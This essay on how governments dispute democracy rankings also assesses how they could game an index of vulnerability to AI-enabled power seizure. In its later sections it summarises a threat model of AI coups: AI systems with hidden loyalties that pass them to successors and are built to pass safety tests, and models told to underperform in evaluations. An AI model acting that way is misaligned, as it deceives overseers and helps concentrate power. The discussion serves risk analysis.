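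A rival index would do little to address Sanyal's worry about borrowing costs unless credit-rating agencies, or the datasets they rely on, started to use it. That seems unlikely for a new index with close ties to the country it rates favorably. The index can have a faster effect on opinion within India, where a headline ranking the country 50 places ahead of the United States is useful even if no investor reads it.

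### The loss of American money

The biggest blow to Freedom House came from the US government, which had funded much of its work. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered a freeze on American foreign aid. The freeze eventually ended more than 80% of Freedom House's programmes, which had operated in more than 140 countries. LayoffTracker's *Freedom House Inc layoffs in 2025*, a record of official notices, lists 76 job losses in April and another 30 in May.

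The cuts affected Freedom House's publications very differently, depending on who had paid for them:

| Publication | American government funding | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nations in Transit, on formerly communist countries | Fully terminated | Freedom House stopped producing it |
| Freedom on the Net, on internet freedom in 72 countries | A grant worth half the yearly budget, ended in March 2025 | Freedom House had much less capacity to produce it |
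| China Dissent Monitor, on protests in China | Terminated | Its website went offline for several months, until private donors paid to restart it in June 2025 |
| Freedom in the World | None | Freedom House shortened many country reports for the 2025 edition |

The cancelled grants hurt Freedom in the World even though it took no government money. Freedom House had to use some of its general funds for costs the grants had paid for, and it laid off staff who had split their time between Freedom in the World and other projects. A ranking funded without government money can therefore still lose staff when a government stops funding its producer's other work.

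There is little reason to think the Trump administration meant to punish Freedom House for a rating. The freeze applied to foreign aid in general, and it came more than a year before Freedom House took three points off the United States' score in the 2026 edition. But it affected Freedom House much as a targeted cut would have. An organisation that ranked countries by their vulnerability to an AI-enabled power seizure could lose its funds just as suddenly if it relied on one government, even if that government had never read the ranking.

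Losing the money didn't make Freedom House more cautious about the United States. The three-point fall brought the country's total decline since 2005 to 12 points. Among countries rated Free, only Nauru and Bulgaria have fallen further. In November 2026, Freedom House launched a quarterly review of American democracy, the *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), with the Charles F. Kettering Foundation, which is private and US-based. The first issue covers July to mid-October 2026. It gives two of its eight categories, government accountability and media freedom, its worst grade, "serious concern". It rates five others "under pressure" and one stable.

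Most of the 12-point fall in Freedom House's rating of the United States came before the freeze, so the loss of its grants cannot explain it. Freedom House still depended on American money then and had more reason to be lenient. V-Dem also lowered its rating of the United States in 2026, which suggests that the rest of the fall was not simply a reaction to the lost grants.

### Sanctions and bans

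China imposed sanctions on Michael Abramowitz, then the president of Freedom House, on 10 August 2020. He was one of 11 Americans sanctioned, along with six members of Congress and the heads of Human Rights Watch and three organisations that promote democracy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the sanctions were for their "egregious behaviors on Hong Kong-related issues" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2020*, 2020). Three days earlier, the United States had announced sanctions on 11 officials from Hong Kong and mainland China. The matching number suggests that China mainly wanted to retaliate.

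Fortune (2020) reported that China didn't explain what the sanctions would involve. In Freedom House's press release *Hong Kong* (2020), Abramowitz called them "simple retaliation", and the organisation said it would keep supporting democratic rights in the city. The sanctions didn't discourage Freedom House from expanding its work on China. In 2022 it launched the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests there, but three years later the American funding cut took the monitor's website offline for months.

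Russia went further on 7 May 2024, when its prosecutors declared Freedom House an "undesirable organisation". This effectively banned anyone from working for the group or having links with it (The Moscow Times, 2024). Russia had passed the law behind such bans in 2015 and had since used it against about 160 organisations, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia declares US-based NGO Freedom House 'undesirable' organization*. The prosecutors accused Freedom House of promoting American dominance and discrediting the Russian army. They also objected to its calls for aid to Ukraine and tougher sanctions on Russia, the state news agency TASS reported.

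Neither China nor Russia gave Freedom House's ratings as a main reason for acting against it. China punished a group of critics during a dispute over Hong Kong, and Russia banned an organisation that supported its enemy in a war and helped its domestic opponents. Both might well have acted even if Freedom House had never published a score. A producer that only compiled a ranking, without funding activists or calling for sanctions, would probably give governments fewer reasons to punish or ban it.

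A ban can still damage the ratings. Freedom House can score Russia from abroad, but people inside the country take a serious risk if they help its analysts. That would make it harder to find out how a court or a local election really worked, and Freedom House would have to rely more on exiles and published reports. A government could then complain that the rating came from people who hadn't seen the country for years.

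### What pushback achieves

If India lobbied to improve its scores, it had little success. The Economist Intelligence Unit and the hunger index's publishers refused its requests, and Freedom House later lowered India's score again. India did rise in the Democracy Index from 53rd in 2020 to 46th in 2021, the year its diplomats met the Economist Intelligence Unit. But EAC-PM (2023), a paper from the prime minister's economic advisers, attributes the improvement mainly to the government's withdrawal of farm reforms that had set off mass protests. The advisers were critics of the index and had no obvious reason to deny that lobbying had worked.

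These refusals don't prove that pressure always fails, because a successful attempt may never become public. For nearly three years, hardly anyone outside the World Bank knew that its managers had altered China's data. Governments probably have the best chance of changing a rating when the producer needs something from them. The Bank wanted China's support for its capital increase, while the Economist Intelligence Unit and the hunger index's publishers, which resisted India's pressure, weren't asking India for anything comparable.

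Governments may also aim a rebuttal at voters, and it can then succeed even if the score never changes. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Jamie Gruffydd-Jones have both argued that foreign criticism can make citizens rally behind their government, particularly when it comes from a rival country. Jaishankar's remarks about self-appointed custodians encourage this reaction by presenting a judgement on the government as an insult to the nation. Pro-government Indian media also gave much attention to Salvatore Babones, an American-born sociologist who argued that V-Dem's experts were reporting the mood of an anti-Modi elite.

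Finding out whether such replies persuade people requires an experiment. Researchers could show one group of citizens a bad rating, a second group the same rating with the government's rebuttal, and a third group neither. Suppose 60% of the third group approved of the government. If approval were 55% among people who saw only the rating and 59% among those who also saw the rebuttal, the rebuttal would have reversed most of the drop. If approval were instead 63% among people who saw only the rating, the criticism itself would have backfired, and the government would have reason to publicise it. A government could respond angrily in either case, so its anger isn't evidence of a public backlash. Doshi and colleagues' experiment in India didn't test what happened when ministers attacked the ranking's producer.

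Pressure on local experts may have done more harm than any of the public statements. Lindberg told openDemocracy that two well-known Indian professors had asked to leave V-Dem's international advisory board because Modi's party and its supporters were harassing them. He said one of them had more or less been forced out of his university. The Reporters' Collective found that the government had also listed in its files the names of seven researchers in India who had contributed to the Democracy Index. There is no evidence of what officials did with the list. But anyone who heard about it might hesitate to help with the next edition, or might answer its questions more cautiously, and readers would be unable to see the effect in India's score.

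## Whether democracy ratings are biased, as governments claim

A government that attacks a rating to protect itself may still be right about the rating. The usual complaints about Freedom House are that its scores favour American allies, that American money shapes them, that a few people's opinions decide them, and that they impose a Western idea of democracy. Each is at least partly true, but few show that a particular country's score is wrong.

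### Whether American allies get better scores

A country friendly with the United States may score well simply because it is democratic. Steiner (2016), in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices*, therefore compared Freedom House's scores with those of other democracy indices. Indices disagree for many reasons, but the disagreements shouldn't depend on a country's relations with the United States. Steiner tested this with data on diplomatic contacts, votes at the United Nations, shared alliances and American aid.

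He found strong and consistent evidence that before 1988 Freedom House overrated countries with close ties to the United States. The evidence for the years after 1989 was less consistent. An earlier manuscript, *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* (2011), called the later bias smaller but still present. Most of the later data stop in 2000, so they are of little use for judging today's ratings.

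Bush (2017), in *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, also tested for bias. Countries aligned with American foreign policy tended to score better in Freedom House than in Polity, a dataset popular with academics, as she explained in the Washington Post's *Should we trust democracy ratings?*

Neither study directly estimated the size of the bias, according to Royce, in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, which a Russian journal accepted in January 2026. Royce, who works at a Moscow university, made his own estimate for 1972 to 2018. He measured democracy with two parts of Polity, and closeness to the United States by a country's UN votes and the sources of its weapons. With everything on a scale from 0 to 100, his result was:

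Freedom House score = 0.646 × democracy + 0.399 × closeness − 4.8

Suppose two countries both have a democracy value of 70, but one has a closeness of 30 and the other 70. The formula predicts scores of about 52 and 68, a gap of nearly one point on the seven-point scale that Freedom House used at the time. Royce also found that the effect of closeness grew relative to that of democracy, from 41% as large in 1972–1991 to 84% in 2014–2018. Steiner, by contrast, had found weaker evidence of bias after the Cold War.

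Royce is openly hostile to Freedom House, which he calls functionally part of the American government, but the bigger problem is his method. It counts any gap between Freedom House's scores and his Polity measure as bias if the gap correlates with closeness to the United States. Freedom House also scores things that his measure covers in little detail, such as independent courts. If countries with independent courts tend to vote with the United States, his method will count the higher scores they earn for those courts as favouritism.

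UN votes are a particularly problematic way to test for bias. Meyerrose and Nooruddin found that governments that erode their own democracies side with autocracies, and against Western democracies, on sensitive human rights questions. A government that jails its critics may therefore lose points and vote with the United States less often in the same years, even if Freedom House is unbiased. Royce also rejected V-Dem as a benchmark, partly because it rated Qatar above Russia, which excluded a source that might have contradicted his findings.

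Freedom House probably did favour American allies during the Cold War. It may still, but Royce's figure is probably too high. Being an ally doesn't prevent a downgrade. The V-Dem Institute's 2026 report lists seven European Union members and the United Kingdom among the countries becoming less democratic. However, an ally could lose points and still score higher than it deserves.

### American money and American officials

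Freedom House did come to depend on US government funding. By Royce's count, the government's share rose from 38% in 1991–92 to 92% in 2020–21. Wikipedia's *Freedom House* article gives the same figure as Royce for 2016 (86%) but a lower one for 2006.

Most of this government money was for work other than the ratings. Freedom House's *FIW 2016 Acknowledgements* (2016) and *FIW 2017 Acknowledgements* (2017) list private donors to Freedom in the World, such as the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Lilly Endowment. But the people who produced the ratings still worked for an organisation that needed government grants.

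Many of Freedom House's leaders had worked in government. Royce found that 62% of its 39 senior figures in 2000 had at some point been officials of the American government or a major American party. Bush traced the careers of six executive directors, and all six had worked for the government or the military.

If money caused the bias, the bias should have grown as the money did. But Steiner found weaker evidence of bias in the 1990s, when the US government's share of Freedom House's funding nearly doubled. Royce found that bias and funding rose together, though that could be a coincidence. The funding cuts of 2025 allow a better test, but it will take several editions to see the result. If American money had been raising allies' scores, Freedom House should now start to rate them lower relative to other indices. Bush puts more weight on shared beliefs about democracy than on money, and any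 bias from those beliefs would outlast the grants.

The State Department's trafficking grades raise a more direct concern about bias than Freedom House's ratings do, because the department employs both the people who grade countries and the diplomats who need those countries' cooperation. Freedom House's staff may see the world much as American diplomats do, but they don't work alongside them. Jordan's downgrade was apparently meant to speed up a stalled law, and it may have helped trafficking victims there. But it gives any government with a low grade a fair reason to ask whether the department was judging its record or putting pressure on it, and the department can't give an independent answer.

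### How few people decide a score

One man's opinions really did decide Freedom House's early ratings. Raymond Gastil, a social scientist, produced them from the 1970s until 1989 with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. He later said that he had relied on "hunches and intuitions", according to the Washington Post article. A team took over in 1990. More than 80 analysts and nearly 30 advisers worked on the 2016 edition, according to *Freedom in the World 2016* (2016), and the number of analysts has grown since.

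Each V-Dem expert answers questions about only certain countries and subjects. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study of how well language models perform political science tasks, reports a median of six experts per V-Dem score. So a government that complains that about six people judged its courts may well be right.

Ratings also depend on who the experts are. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas 2025) uses a survey of experts on Uganda and V-Dem's own data to compare experts who were citizens of the country they rated with experts who weren't. The citizens usually gave higher ratings, partly because they had different information and understood democracy differently, and partly out of loyalty to their country. This partly supports governments that complain about harsh outsiders, but the outsiders may be more accurate. Most V-Dem experts are citizens or residents of the country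 they rate.

Replacing the experts with software would not remove the need for judgement. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) tested language models on V-Dem's questions and found that they mostly agreed with the experts, but where they disagreed, some models consistently rated countries too low and others too high. *JEV versus LLMs* warns that even close agreement could be misleading, because a model may have memorised V-Dem's published scores.

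### Whether shared pessimism explains the global decline

More experts would not help if they all erred in the same direction. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, two American political scientists, raised this possibility in an article that led to a debate in the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* in 2024. They looked for signs of decline that take little judgement to record, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election. Ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and leaders weren't evading term limits more often. More journalists were in prison, but fewer died for their work.

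Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their answer to critics, compare an index of such indicators with the averages from V-Dem and Freedom House. The index is mostly flat in recent years, while the other two fall modestly. One explanation is that experts have become gloomier. News coverage of democratic decline grew a great deal, and people who read it may judge the same conduct more harshly than they once did. The argument can be put in one line:

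change in score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

If a country's true level of democracy stays at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all its experts start rating it 0.03 lower, its score falls to 0.57. Adding a hundred experts with the same outlook would still give 0.57. V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for experts who are always stricter than their colleagues, but it probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at once. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede this in V-Dem's reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*.

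The other explanation is that leaders now weaken democracy in ways that election results don't show, for example by taking control of broadcasters and courts. Little and Meng accept this may be part of the answer, but ask why such leaders aren't staying in power longer.

Knutsen and colleagues looked for traces of shared pessimism in V-Dem's data:

| What they checked | What shared pessimism should produce | What they found |
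|---|---|---|
| Changes in countries' electoral democracy scores, 2012 to 2022 | Declines almost everywhere | 32 countries fell, 11 rose and more than 100 had no clear change |
| Experts' revisions of their own earlier scores, from 2019 | Many revisions, mostly downwards | Fewer than 1.4% of experts revised any score, with no downward pattern |
| Yearly changes across countries | Scores that move more in step | Changes had become less alike, if anything |

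These results make it unlikely that pessimism lowered every country's score equally. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that it lowered scores only for countries often in the news. The second test is also weak, because experts who have become more pessimistic won't revise their old scores if they never look back at them.

The V-Dem researchers' stronger reply was that the supposedly objective indicators have problems too. One index of competition in parliamentary elections has seven levels, but five of them describe parliaments where the opposition has no seats, so a government could do a lot of damage to democracy while staying in the top two levels. Term limits are an ambiguous indicator, since Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, adopted them while he was centralising power. Factual data also involves judgement. In one election dataset, pairs of coders agreed in only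 83% of cases on average.

Other studies didn't settle the matter. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, rebuilt democracy scores from observable facts. They took the result as evidence of decline, but Little and Meng point out that the decline was tiny and well within the margin of error. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that people who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts. This is reassuring about V-Dem's choice of experts, but the whole profession could still have become too pessimistic.

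Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* by surveying 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If gloom about the world affects how experts see a country, the first group should have been more negative about theirs. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group averaged 0.31 and the second 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unexpectedly, being asked about the world first did make experts more negative about their country's restaurants.

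Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgments about the subject they know best. But changing the order of two questions is a very mild treatment, and both groups had already lived through the same ten years of bad news.

The study also found that experts who were gloomier about the world had lowered their own country's scores by more between 2012 and 2023. In a simulation, replacing the mostly pessimistic experts with equally optimistic ones moved the typical change in a score from −0.03 to 0.04, where −1 would be a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom. Marquardt and colleagues call this a minor effect. It is small compared with the whole scale, but larger than the average change in the experts' scores, which was only −0.03. If pessimism had caused the entire difference, switching to neutral experts would have been enough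 to erase the average decline. Pessimism probably didn't cause all of the difference, because an expert who has watched one country deteriorate is likely to become gloomier about the rest of the world as well.

The question is still open in 2026. Expert pessimism could plausibly explain some of a small drop in the world average, but it poorly explains a large fall in one country. The debate therefore does little to help a government dispute its own score. Little and Meng say they don't claim that experts have misjudged any particular country. And if pessimism lowered every score by the same amount, no country's rank would change.

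### Whose idea of democracy

Governments are right that the ratings are based on a particular idea of democracy. Gastil described his standard as the traditional political rights and civil liberties of Western democracies. The choice of definition affects scores. According to the Washington Post article, the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, whose broader definition includes the quality of governance, tended to give Russia a better score than Freedom House did.

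Steiner's test couldn't detect this kind of bias, as he acknowledges, because the indices he compared are based on much the same idea of democracy. If they all undervalue something, comparing them won't reveal it.

Some producers make their choice of definition easier to see. V-Dem distinguishes five principles of democracy: electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian (*Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, 2024). International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices* (2026) covers 174 countries and gives no overall democracy score, so readers have to decide which aspects matter to them.

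Western conservatives have also complained about the definition. The Heritage Foundation's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* (2018) accused Freedom House of bias against mainstream conservative parties in five countries. One of its examples was Freedom House's criticism of a 2015 immigration bill that would have required landlords to check their tenants' immigration status. Both sides could agree on what the bill said and still disagree about whether it made the country less free.

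A government may reasonably prefer a narrower definition, such as the one Little and Meng use, which centres on competitive elections. India gets full marks for national elections and would do well under it. But this is an argument about what to call a country with fair elections and weak civil liberties. It doesn't show that Freedom House was wrong about India's sedition cases.

### What an accurate complaint looks like

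An accurate complaint identifies something that other people can check. *Inside the V-Dem Rankings*, a critique that focuses on India, argues that one-party dictatorships can score higher than real democracies on V-Dem's election indicators. Anyone can look for examples because V-Dem publishes its experts' scores. If the critique is right, there is a problem with many countries' scores, whether or not India's is fair.

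*A Flawed Measure of Democracy*, an article in the Indian magazine Open, quotes V-Dem researchers' admission that democracy is a contested concept and that measures of it may disagree, then objects that V-Dem's reports call India an electoral autocracy. The quotation is accurate, but the caveat applies to every country and doesn't identify an error in India's score. The measures also don't disagree much about India. *Inside the V-Dem Rankings* itself notes that V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit all place the country relatively low.

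A fair complaint about a rating should hold other countries to the same standard. Suppose a country gets 2 out of 4 for its courts, and its officials point out that a neighbour with the same record got 3. The ranking's producer could raise the country's score or lower the neighbour's. Officials who want accurate ratings should accept either correction, while those who only want a better rank will accept only a higher score for their own country.

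The motive behind a complaint is a poor guide to whether it is true. Royce plainly wants to discredit Freedom House, but he published a formula that other researchers can test against a different benchmark. The White House's reply to V-Dem contained nothing they could test in this way.

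## How governments could game a ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure

Most disputes about a democracy score concern something that has already happened, such as an arrest or an election. A ranking of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizure would rate countries on an event with no track record, so nobody could check the ranking against past cases. Researchers who study ordinary coups do have past cases. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which draws on four decades of data from 150 countries, concludes that researchers can measure the conditions that raise the risk but can't predict the exact timing. The producer of the AI ranking would have to work out from theory which conditions make an AI-enabled seizure more likely, and would depend on the governments it was rating for much of its information.

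### Three risk factors that outsiders can hardly see

The most detailed theory comes from the research organisation Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways that advanced AI could help a small group take over a state. They wrote in April 2025 that all three risks depended on AI much more capable than the systems of the time.

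One risk is AI that is loyal to whoever holds an office. A president who wants to dissolve parliament today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. A workforce of AI systems could obey the president alone. Davidson and his colleagues imagine an army that buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for which comes first. The government could truthfully tell a ranking's producer that its robots obey the law. Outsiders might learn what the robots do with an illegal order only when someone gave one. Figures on how much of the army is automated wouldn't help much either, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

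AI could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its systems to build successors that secretly serve that person, and those successors could pass the loyalty on to later systems, including one that an army buys. Such a system would be built to pass safety tests. Auditors might need its training data and access to its internal workings to find the loyalty, and they could still miss it if the company's AI was far better than theirs. The government itself might not know about the loyalty, so its defence ministry could answer a questionnaire from the ranking's producer honestly and still be completely wrong.

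The remaining risk is that a few people get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. Forethought noted in 2025 that AI companies already used new models internally for months before releasing them, and no rule required them to publish what those models could do. Someone who controlled a model might also instruct it to do badly in tests.

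Doing Business measured how many days it took to register a firm, which outsiders could check by asking firms. None of these three risks has a comparable measure. The ranking's producer would have to measure things related to them, such as laws and oversight bodies, which governments can change without reducing the risk.

### The CORDA pilot

The closest published attempt at such a ranking is CORDA, a 2026 pilot index that scores 27 countries on their vulnerability to democratic backsliding made worse by AI. Backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks on power. CORDA combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about democracy's general health, and groups them under five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, state capacity and polarisation. A higher score means less vulnerability.

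The scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and the top ten are all liberal democracies. That is plausible, but three-quarters of the indicators aren't about AI, so the list was very likely to look much like an ordinary democracy ranking.

In tests, CORDA's ranking hardly changed with different weights or different ways of filling gaps in the data, but it did change when a geometric average of the drivers replaced the ordinary one. A geometric average multiplies the scores and takes a root, which penalises unevenness. A country with two drivers at 80 and 20 has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric average of √(80 × 20), or 40. New Zealand, which has a relatively weak score for polarisation, fell from 10th place to 19th with the same data. A government in its position would have an obvious reason to lobby for the ordinary average, and could make a respectable case for it,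 since both methods are defensible.

The index also leaves out a large part of the danger. A company executive who secretly controlled an army's robots could take over a country that had shown no backsliding. CORDA's driver for state capacity covers whether AI is developing faster than governments can regulate it, but not the use of AI inside the executive branch. A president could replace thousands of civil servants with loyal AI systems without directly worsening the country's score. CORDA's creators acknowledge this gap and want to work on it. It will be hard to close because a government that uses AI well may be better at both regulating companies and watching its opponents.

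CORDA's creators also included the general democracy indicators so that an autocracy would lose more points than a democracy with the same AI. They did this after talking to Jeba Sania, a Harvard researcher whose case studies had suggested that even fairly simple AI was risky in authoritarian states. The published research gives this design less support. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary with the type of regime, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike, with no clear pattern.

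Six systems are too few to show how common these features are, and the study didn't cover what might offset them. Amsterdam scrapped its system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found bias, while the Chinese and Russian systems were still expanding. So democracies may well be safer, as CORDA assumes. But a producer that builds this assumption into the score could overlook a democracy that is becoming more dangerous.

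Other projects cover related subjects. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* has ranked countries since 2021 by how well their AI policies and practices match democratic values. It began with 30 countries and 12 metrics. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* offers a framework for thinking about the worst outcomes but doesn't score anyone. Academics have also proposed an index of how AI shifts power, which would compare groups such as technology companies and civil society rather than countries.

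### What governments could do to five likely indicators

A fuller ranking would probably use indicators based on the protections that Forethought and others recommend. Five likely ones are legal limits on AI, published inventories of government AI, independent oversight, wide access to powerful AI, and human approval for the use of force. No government has yet had a reason to game such a ranking, so the possibilities in this table are inferences from how governments have treated earlier rankings and how they already handle AI:

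| Indicator | Satisfied on paper | Hidden by classification | Moved to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on AI | Pass a law with no penalties | Put the exceptions in a secret order | Buy data that agencies may not collect themselves |
| Inventory of government AI | List hundreds of trivial uses | Omit military and intelligence systems | Pay for a finished service and list no AI |
| Independent oversight | Create a body with no power to stop anything | Refuse inspectors security clearance | Let firms withhold details as trade secrets |
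| Access to powerful AI | License many providers that all rely on one model | Keep the best models in a secret programme | Give officials private access through one firm |
| Human approval for force | Have someone approve each strike within seconds | Keep the approval procedure secret | Hire a security firm that the army's rules don't cover |

Legal limits are the easiest for a producer to code and probably the easiest for a government to fake. In 2022 Russia passed a law that restricts how organisations handle and share biometric data, such as images of faces, but it exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement. Moscow's metro uses Sfera, a facial recognition system that officials presented as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues cite reports that, by 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. A coder who gave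 one point for having a biometric privacy law could give that point to Russia.

A real rule can also be narrow. The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to unarmed vehicles. There may be good reasons for these exclusions, and other rules may cover what this one leaves out. But hacking an army's robots is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought worries about, so a point for this policy would reflect protection against only some of the risk.

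The executive branch also wrote the policy and can rewrite it. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what would protect people if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Whatever the revision contained, a yearly ranking could have given the United States credit for a rule just before it changed. A statute would be harder to change, though a leader whose party controls the legislature could still do it.

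Private owners of surveillance data can help a government get around a law without breaking it. In the United States, businesses and homeowners' associations buy licence plate cameras from Flock Safety and own the data. Sania and colleagues describe how informal arrangements to share this data with police have let federal agencies avoid state restrictions. An indicator based on what the law allows the government to collect would miss data obtained this way.

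### Inventories of government AI

An inventory of a government's AI uses could help reduce secrecy, and the United States has one of the most detailed. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of this growth probably came from clearer instructions, and some from agencies using more AI.

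The inventory is least informative about the parts of government where a power seizure would be most likely to start. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), instructions from the White House budget office, exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. Other agencies must report their AI to the budget office but can keep some entries off the public list. The rules forbid them from withholding an entry just to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders would struggle to check why an entry was missing. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges its public list of 315 entries is incomplete. The inventories also leave out AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration launched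 in 2025 to cut waste.

Agencies can also change how risky a system looks by reclassifying it. Under Joe Biden, US agencies had to flag AI that could affect people's rights or safety if it would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that was "the principal basis" for an outcome. A system that tells an officer whom to investigate can strongly influence an outcome without being its principal basis. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across 2024 and 2025 and found that 85% of those flagged in 2024 kept an equivalent label in 2025. Another 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In over half of the 32 cases, the reason was that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

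Agencies must publish details of the safeguards, such as testing and appeals, on AI uses they label high-impact. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked at least some of this information. Many of these failings are probably ordinary carelessness, and none are evidence of gaming, since agencies weren't trying to improve a rank. When GAO, Congress's audit office, checked 20 agencies' lists for 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them, and two lists included things that weren't AI. But a government that did want a better rank could easily pass off deliberate gaps as carelessness.

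A country whose rules covered only state-owned AI systems could shorten its inventory by renting systems instead. This would be harder under the American rules, which require agencies to list AI that someone else built for them. Of the uses in operation whose origins agencies disclosed, 72% involved a contractor, so much of the knowledge about how those systems behave may still be outside the government.

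It isn't clear whether a long inventory should raise a country's score. Governments can pad their lists with meeting schedulers if the producer treats length as a sign of openness, and they will leave systems out if it treats length as a sign of dependence on AI. What the systems do matters more than how many there are. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* mentions an office in the health department that hired the data company Palantir to flag grant applications that didn't fit the administration's ideology. That system is much stronger evidence of concentrated power than several hundred email sorters, but a simple count gives it the same weight as one of them.

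### Oversight and access

A government could satisfy an oversight indicator by setting up a body that reads whatever agencies send it. Police who search Flock Safety's camera data, for example, have to log a reason, but investigations found that the reasons were often too vague for anyone to audit the searches. A ranking could still count these logs. Sania and colleagues call such arrangements symbolic safeguards, because they make a system look legitimate without restraining anyone.

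Good oversight can also make a country look worse. Amsterdam tested its welfare system and published the results, so researchers know that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who weren't Dutch citizens. Outside evaluators from the University of Essex found that British police had wide discretion over how they used facial recognition vans. Much less information is available about oversight of Sfera, of the Chinese police platform in Xinjiang, or of Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Marking countries down for every published fault would reward governments that publish nothing.

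Access to AI causes a different problem, because wider access isn't always safer. Forethought wants many people to have AI that is good at strategy, so that no small group can outthink everyone else. But it doesn't want AI for designing weapons to spread, and recommends that several government bodies supervise its use. A government that kept a powerful model to itself could therefore claim, perhaps truthfully, that it was preventing terrorism.

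Counting suppliers could be misleading too. An army might buy from five companies that all build on the same AI developer's model, so a hidden loyalty in that model could affect everything it bought. Hardware is easier to count than software, but most countries have little control over it. Stead and Hobbs note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This matters globally but does little to distinguish, say, Kenya from Peru. Both could improve their scores by encouraging local companies to offer AI services, while everything still ran in the same foreign data centres.

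### Human approval for the use of force

A government could meet a requirement that a person approve the use of force with a cursory check, and a coder who asked only whether a human approved each strike would have to answer yes. The Israeli military said its analysts checked whether each person Lavender picked out was a lawful target. But according to investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the analysts spent only 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. At that speed, one analyst could approve 180 targets an hour.

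The wording of the rules leaves room for this. The American policy requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that others prefer "meaningful human control" or "effective human control". Governments could therefore choose whichever phrase fits what they already do. A Senate committee voted in June 2026 to put the "appropriate levels" wording into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would involve. The bill would also make the military report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. Compliance with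 those duties would be much easier to verify, at least for members of Congress, but the information might be classified.

More fundamentally, a country could score well on this indicator and still be vulnerable to a coup. Armies adopted the idea of human control mainly to prevent unlawful or accidental killing, which one careful person can do, but preventing a coup takes several people who can refuse orders. If every armed robot needed the president's personal approval to fire, the country would have complete human control over its weapons, but it would also have given one person an army. Forethought recommends instead that orders pass through several officers or need several people's consent.

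### How secrecy can raise a score

Missing data makes these problems worse, because a producer has to decide what to do when a country publishes nothing. CORDA leaves missing indicators out of the average because data was scarce, and acknowledges this as a weakness.

Suppose a country has the scores below on five equally weighted indicators. Its government doubles the score for legal limits by passing a law limiting AI, which it never enforces. It then classifies its inventory of government AI as secret.

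| | Before | After the law | After the law and the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Inventory | 20 | 20 | Missing |
| Oversight | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Access | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Human approval | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average, ignoring missing data** | **40** | **48** | **55** |
| **Average, counting missing data as zero** | **40** | **48** | **44** |

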